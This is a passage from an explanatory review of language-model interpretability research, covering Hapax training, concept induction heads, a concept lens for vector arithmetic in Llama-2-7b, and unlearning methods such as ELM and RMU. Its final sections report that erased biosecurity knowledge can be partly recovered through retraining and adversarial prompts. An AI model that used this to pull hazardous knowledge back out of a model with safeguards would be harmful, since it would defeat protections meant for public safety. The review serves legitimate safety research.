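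Token copying might still be a necessary stage in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000, and Yin and Steinhardt saw many induction heads become function vector heads. Feucht's team saw something similar in OLMo-2-7b, where some of the top concept heads had started out as token copiers. Testing whether the early stage is necessary required interfering with it during training.

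### Training a model that gains nothing from copying

Şahin and colleagues did so with Hapax, named after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. A language model normally learns by predicting every token and adjusting its weights according to its errors. Hapax ignores the errors at positions where an induction head could have supplied the answer. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, these positions are

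$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

If "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice in a text, the model still receives the second "Dursley" as input but isn't trained to predict it. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens as prediction targets. The team trained a Hapax model with the rule and an ordinary model without it, each with a billion parameters and the same starting weights.

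By the end of training, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. A control run rules out the smaller number of counted tokens as the cause. After 5,000 steps, a model trained with the same number of positions excluded at random scored 93.5% on this test, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples in each prompt. In some tasks the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded it. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, from the revised version of the paper.

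| Type of task (number of tasks) | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms, synonyms, antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
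| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Overall, the Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary one in the standard test and better when the right answer was kept out of the examples. The second comparison overstates its advantage, however. One of the sentence-level tasks is to label a text as positive or negative. When the right label is kept out, all five examples show the wrong one, so a model that tends to repeat what it has seen will nearly always be wrong. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. Hapax has the opposite bias, because its training counts only positions where repeating the previous continuation would be wrong. Its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

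The fairest comparisons therefore come from tasks whose answers seldom recur, where keeping the answer out makes almost no difference. Hapax clearly outperformed the ordinary model on word forms, synonyms and antonyms. It was also slightly better at translation, although both models did poorly. On sentence-level tasks in the standard test, Hapax scored 9.4% and the ordinary model 39.2%, which shows how much the ordinary model gained from labels it could repeat.

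The main result comes from a single random seed for each kind of training. Two more pairs of runs with other seeds showed the same patterns, but they used different hardware and numerical precision. At 2.8 billion parameters, Hapax scored 25.2% on the standard test and the ordinary model scored 23.0%.

Hapax also reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. A stricter version, which treats similar tokens as repeats, cut random repetition by 89%, but its mean accuracy on the 34 tasks was only 10.9%. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the stricter version discards too much useful training signal, since it ignores 52.5% of the tokens. That is plausible, but the loss of copying itself could also explain the low accuracy, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

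Function vector heads and concept heads still formed in the Hapax model, and its concept copying scores were similar to the ordinary model's. Only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever showed a strong induction attention pattern, compared with twelve in the ordinary model. Concept heads evidently don't need many strong token heads to develop from, although a few weak ones might be enough.

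## Can a concept be read out of a model, or removed from it?

Feucht's papers use "concept" in two senses. In the research on copying, a concept is the meaning of a single word or name, such as "waxwing". In the research on removing knowledge, it is a whole subject, such as bioweapons or the Harry Potter novels, including many words and the facts that connect them. Feucht and colleagues have tried to read out the first kind of concept and remove the second. The methods have little in common, so success with one is not evidence that the other works.

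### Building a concept lens

A concept induction head copies the meaning of a word and leaves much else behind, so its weights must separate the two somehow. Feucht and colleagues turned these weights into a tool for reading hidden states. If all of a head's attention falls on one position, the head simply multiplies the hidden state there by its two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The concept lens is the sum of these products over a set $C$ of top-ranked concept heads:

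$$L = \sum_{(l,h)\in C} W_V^{(l,h)}\, W_O^{(l,h)},$$

where $(l,h)$ stands for head $h$ in layer $l$. Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ gives roughly what all these heads together would copy from it. The same sum over the top token induction heads gives a token lens, which should bring out how a word is written.

For Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues used 80 heads of each kind, the number that had worked best in the translation experiments. Adding up heads from different layers is harder to justify, because those heads never receive the same hidden state in a normal run. The team did so because the method had worked in earlier research, and they suggest that representations in the middle layers may be interchangeable.

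The lens produces another long list of numbers. To read this list as tokens, the researchers multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for possible next tokens. Llama-2-7b splits the word "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", and the lens turns the hidden state at "inals" into tokens related to birds, the Catholic clergy or a sports team, depending on the prompt. The demonstration is striking, but a few chosen prompts can't show how often the lens works.

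### Athens − Greece + China

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, a short paper for a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, provides a measurable test. The test is based on an idea from word2vec, a method that Tomas Mikolov and others published in 2013 for representing each word as a list of numbers, or vector. They found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was close to the vector for "queen". The difference between "king" and "queen" was about the same as that between "man" and "woman", so the four vectors roughly formed a parallelogram.

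A modern language model has no single vector for a word of several tokens, so Feucht and colleagues used the hidden state at the word's last token. They ran Llama-2-7b on "She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece" and so on, and saved the last hidden state of each at a chosen layer. They multiplied each one by the lens, computed Athens − Greece + China, and checked whether the nearest of all the countries and capitals in the test was Beijing. In symbols, the test is whether

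$$h_{\text{Athens}}L - h_{\text{Greece}}L + h_{\text{China}}L \approx h_{\text{Beijing}}L.$$

With the concept lens, the nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. The model did about as well when it answered such questions directly after seeing five examples.

The concept lens helps by changing which differences count when the researchers look for the nearest word. It doesn't change the sum itself, since multiplying before or after adding gives the same result. A hidden state for "boat" may also encode that the word starts with b, rhymes with "coat" and is singular. Feucht's January 2026 talk gives the example of a "first letter axis", along which Athens and Beijing differ for reasons that have nothing to do with capitals. Such details affect every distance between raw hidden states, and the lens reduces their effect.

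The token lens did better where the spelling changes. On sums such as coding − code + dance = dancing, Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy with it and about 30% with raw hidden states. Both lenses can get from the noun "cow" to "cows", but only the token lens can get from the verb "search" to "searches", possibly because a verb's ending reflects grammatical agreement more than meaning. This difference between the lenses is better evidence than the 80% alone, because it shows that the choice of heads matters. A lens built from every attention head usually did worse than the better of the two, though not for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

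### Where the arithmetic fails

Many other relations failed, some for mathematical reasons. With opposites, if the step from "possible" to "impossible" is the same as the step from "impossible" to "possible", then the step equals its own reverse and must be zero, which would put both words in the same place. Similarly, "remember" and "run" both have the first letter R, so if the step to that letter were the same for each, the two words would coincide. Such mathematical reasons don't explain other failures, such as matching national parks to states. Feucht and colleagues suggest that those relations may be too complex for the model to encode this directly.

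When the answer is wrong, it is often one of the words in the sum. This could mean that the step from country to capital was too small to move away from the starting word, or that the lens didn't represent the relation at all. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the opening phrase "You will have to pay in", perhaps because a word like "real" is not recognisable as money on its own.

The team also tested how much of the hidden state the lens needs. A single head can use only a small part of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7b's hidden states, but the sum of 80 heads uses them all, so strictly speaking the lens doesn't isolate a smaller "concept subspace". The researchers then kept only the strongest directions in each lens and set the rest to zero. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 directions. In the talk, Feucht acknowledged that this spoiled "this whole story about a 'semantic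 subspace'", and added that cutting the lens down didn't improve it. If the discarded directions had contained only interference, removing them should have helped. The result shows that 256 dimensions are enough for these tasks, which is a weaker claim than that the lens isolates a concept subspace.

These results all come from Llama-2-7b, the only model for which Feucht and colleagues have provided code. The researchers did the arithmetic themselves, so the experiment does not show that the model adds and subtracts in this way. In 2023 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found a hint that models may do so. Late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Medium produce a vector that, added to "Poland", makes the model output "Warsaw". Feucht and colleagues speculate that this vector may be the same as Athens − Greece seen through the concept lens, but they have not tested this.

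### Teaching a model to write like a novice

A developer could remove a subject such as bioweapons from a model by filtering the training text and starting again, but training a large model twice is very expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove knowledge from a trained model, which they call unlearning. One well-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains a model so that its hidden states turn into random vectors when the input is about the unwanted subject.

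Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) objected in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* that methods like this specify how to disrupt a model but not how it should behave afterwards. Their alternative, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), is meant to make the model write about the subject as a novice would. They first posted it in October 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025.

The model itself provides the standard. Put "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" in front of a passage, and the model gives technical continuations a higher probability. Put a similar sentence about a novice there, and it gives them a lower one. By Bayes' rule, comparing the two also shows whether the model would take a continuation for the work of a novice or an expert, so no separate classifier is necessary. With $c_+$ for the novice prefix and $c_-$ for the expert prefix, the target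 probability of the next token $x_t$, given the earlier text $x_{<t}$, is

$$P^{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $P$ is the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change.

Suppose the text is "Harry's best friends are Ron and", and only two continuations are possible. The numbers are invented.

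| Next word | Original | Novice prefix | Expert prefix | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sarah | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With $\eta = 1$, "Hermione" gets 0.80 × 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.53 and "Sarah" gets 0.20 × 0.40/0.10 = 0.80. Scaling these to add up to one gives 0.40 and 0.60. The target for "Hermione" can fall below even the novice's probability because the formula moves probabilities away from the expert's as well as towards the novice's. Gandikota and colleagues chose $\eta = 500$, which puts nearly all the probability on the tokens with the highest ratio of novice to expert probability. They acknowledge that the change may sometimes be too aggressive.

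To move the model towards this target, they freeze its original weights and train small matrices added to a few early layers (4 to 7 in Zephyr-7B, a chat model with open weights). Each added matrix has rank 4, so modifying a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix requires training about 33,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Training the layers in full removed slightly more biosecurity knowledge but cut the general knowledge score from 58.5% to 45.2%.

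The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}.$$

The erase loss compares the edited model with the novice-like target on texts about the subject. Without it, Zephyr's biosecurity score stayed at about its original level. The retain loss compares the edited model with the original on other texts. Without it, the general knowledge score fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. The fluency loss trains the model on passages that the researchers generate from the target distribution. When they left it out, Zephyr produced gibberish when asked about the erased subject, but two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, stayed fluent.

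### What the first tests found

Gandikota and colleagues tested knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so chance is 25%. To measure fluency, they asked the edited model about the erased subject and computed the perplexity of its replies under a second model. Perplexity measures how poorly the second model predicts the text, so lower is better. These are the results for Zephyr-7B.

| | Original | RMU | ELM |
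|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions (%) | 64.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| Cybersecurity questions (%) | 44.3 | 27.3 | 27.2 |
| General knowledge (%) | 58.5 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Perplexity of replies | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 |

On this model the two methods removed about the same amount. RMU kept slightly more general knowledge, but ELM left the model far more fluent. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU's replies were the more fluent, with a perplexity of 3.0 against 7.4 for ELM's, but RMU had removed much less, with a biosecurity score of 46.2% against 32.2% for ELM.

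Text can be predictable and still be poor. When asked about a viral protein, one ELM model switched to computer viruses and a video game. Such changes of subject are partly intended. For smaller models, the researchers added a sentence to the training prompts that calls the subject harmful and proposes a more cheerful one. A model that has learned to change the subject must still recognise it, which would be impossible if it had never encountered the subject.

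Knowledge of Harry Potter was harder to erase. In Llama-2-7B Chat, ELM lowered accuracy on questions about the novels from 66.4% to 38.3%, which is still well above chance. WhoIsHarryPotter, an earlier method designed for this task, lowered it only to 58.6%. RMU lowered it to 51.0%, though Gandikota and colleagues say a wider search of its settings might have improved RMU's result.

They also trained linear probes on Zephyr's hidden states, and these too did little better than chance on the erased subjects. As with token erasure, this doesn't prove that the information is gone.

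### Does the knowledge stay gone?

When Gandikota and colleagues retrained the erased Zephyr model on the original biosecurity texts, its score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering about a third of what it had lost. They interpret this as evidence that erasure makes the knowledge harder to bring back, but not impossible. The texts contain the subject matter, so the model could have learned some of it afresh, and the test doesn't show how much had survived in the weights. In their impact statement, they warn that ELM could create "a false sense of security" and should not be the only safeguard. They had tested it only in English.

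*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used ELM as one of its three unlearning methods because earlier studies had found that these methods balanced removal and general performance well. But doubts about unlearning methods in general were growing. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that retraining can easily reverse many apparent removals. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods, including RMU but not ELM, and concluded that they tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model's other abilities too much.

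Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) ran the most direct retest of ELM in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, using the models that Gandikota's team had released. They confirmed the main result, with Zephyr's biosecurity score falling from 65.9% to 26.6%. They then asked 100 safe biology questions on neighbouring topics. The original Zephyr answered 98% correctly, the ELM version 28% and the RMU version 47%. Gandikota's team had reported only slight losses on related subjects, but had measured them with broader questions from a general-knowledge test. On Llama-3-8B, ELM kept 48%, which was still a severe loss but the best result among the five methods compared.

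GPT-5.2 wrote the safe questions, and no human expert checked the biology set. Zephyr gets about two thirds of the original biosecurity questions right but nearly all of these supposedly PhD-level ones, so they may be easier than intended, or their wording may give the answers away. But neither fault would explain a fall from 98% to 28%.

That fall doesn't mean that ELM destroyed the safe knowledge, because the same edited model answered 93% of the safe questions when given a different prompt format. Much of the hazardous knowledge seems to have survived too. Gandikota's team had found no adversarial prompt that recovered it, but Diamant and colleagues raised the ELM version's biosecurity score to as much as 54%, compared with 36% for RMU. They conclude that many current methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. This seems right for ELM on Zephyr, and it fits the training objective,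 which rewards the model for writing like a novice whether or not its weights still contain the expert's knowledge.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that removed knowledge comes back because existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's hidden states. Retraining easily restores those directions. Changes to minor directions withstand retraining better, so the paper proposes a method that targets them.

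Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) note in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that most removal methods edit the feed-forward layers and leave the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, unchanged. They found that editing the embeddings as well made removal more thorough and more resistant to retraining. If some of a model's information about a subject is already in its token embeddings, ELM's additions in layers 4 to 7 come after that information.

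The same question applies to image generators, and ELM grew partly out of Gandikota's earlier work on stopping them from drawing particular things. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, including Gandikota and Bau, distinguish two ways such a method could work. It might interfere with the process that guides the model towards the requested image, or it might make the image itself less likely whatever the request. They suggest that only the second could remove a concept entirely.
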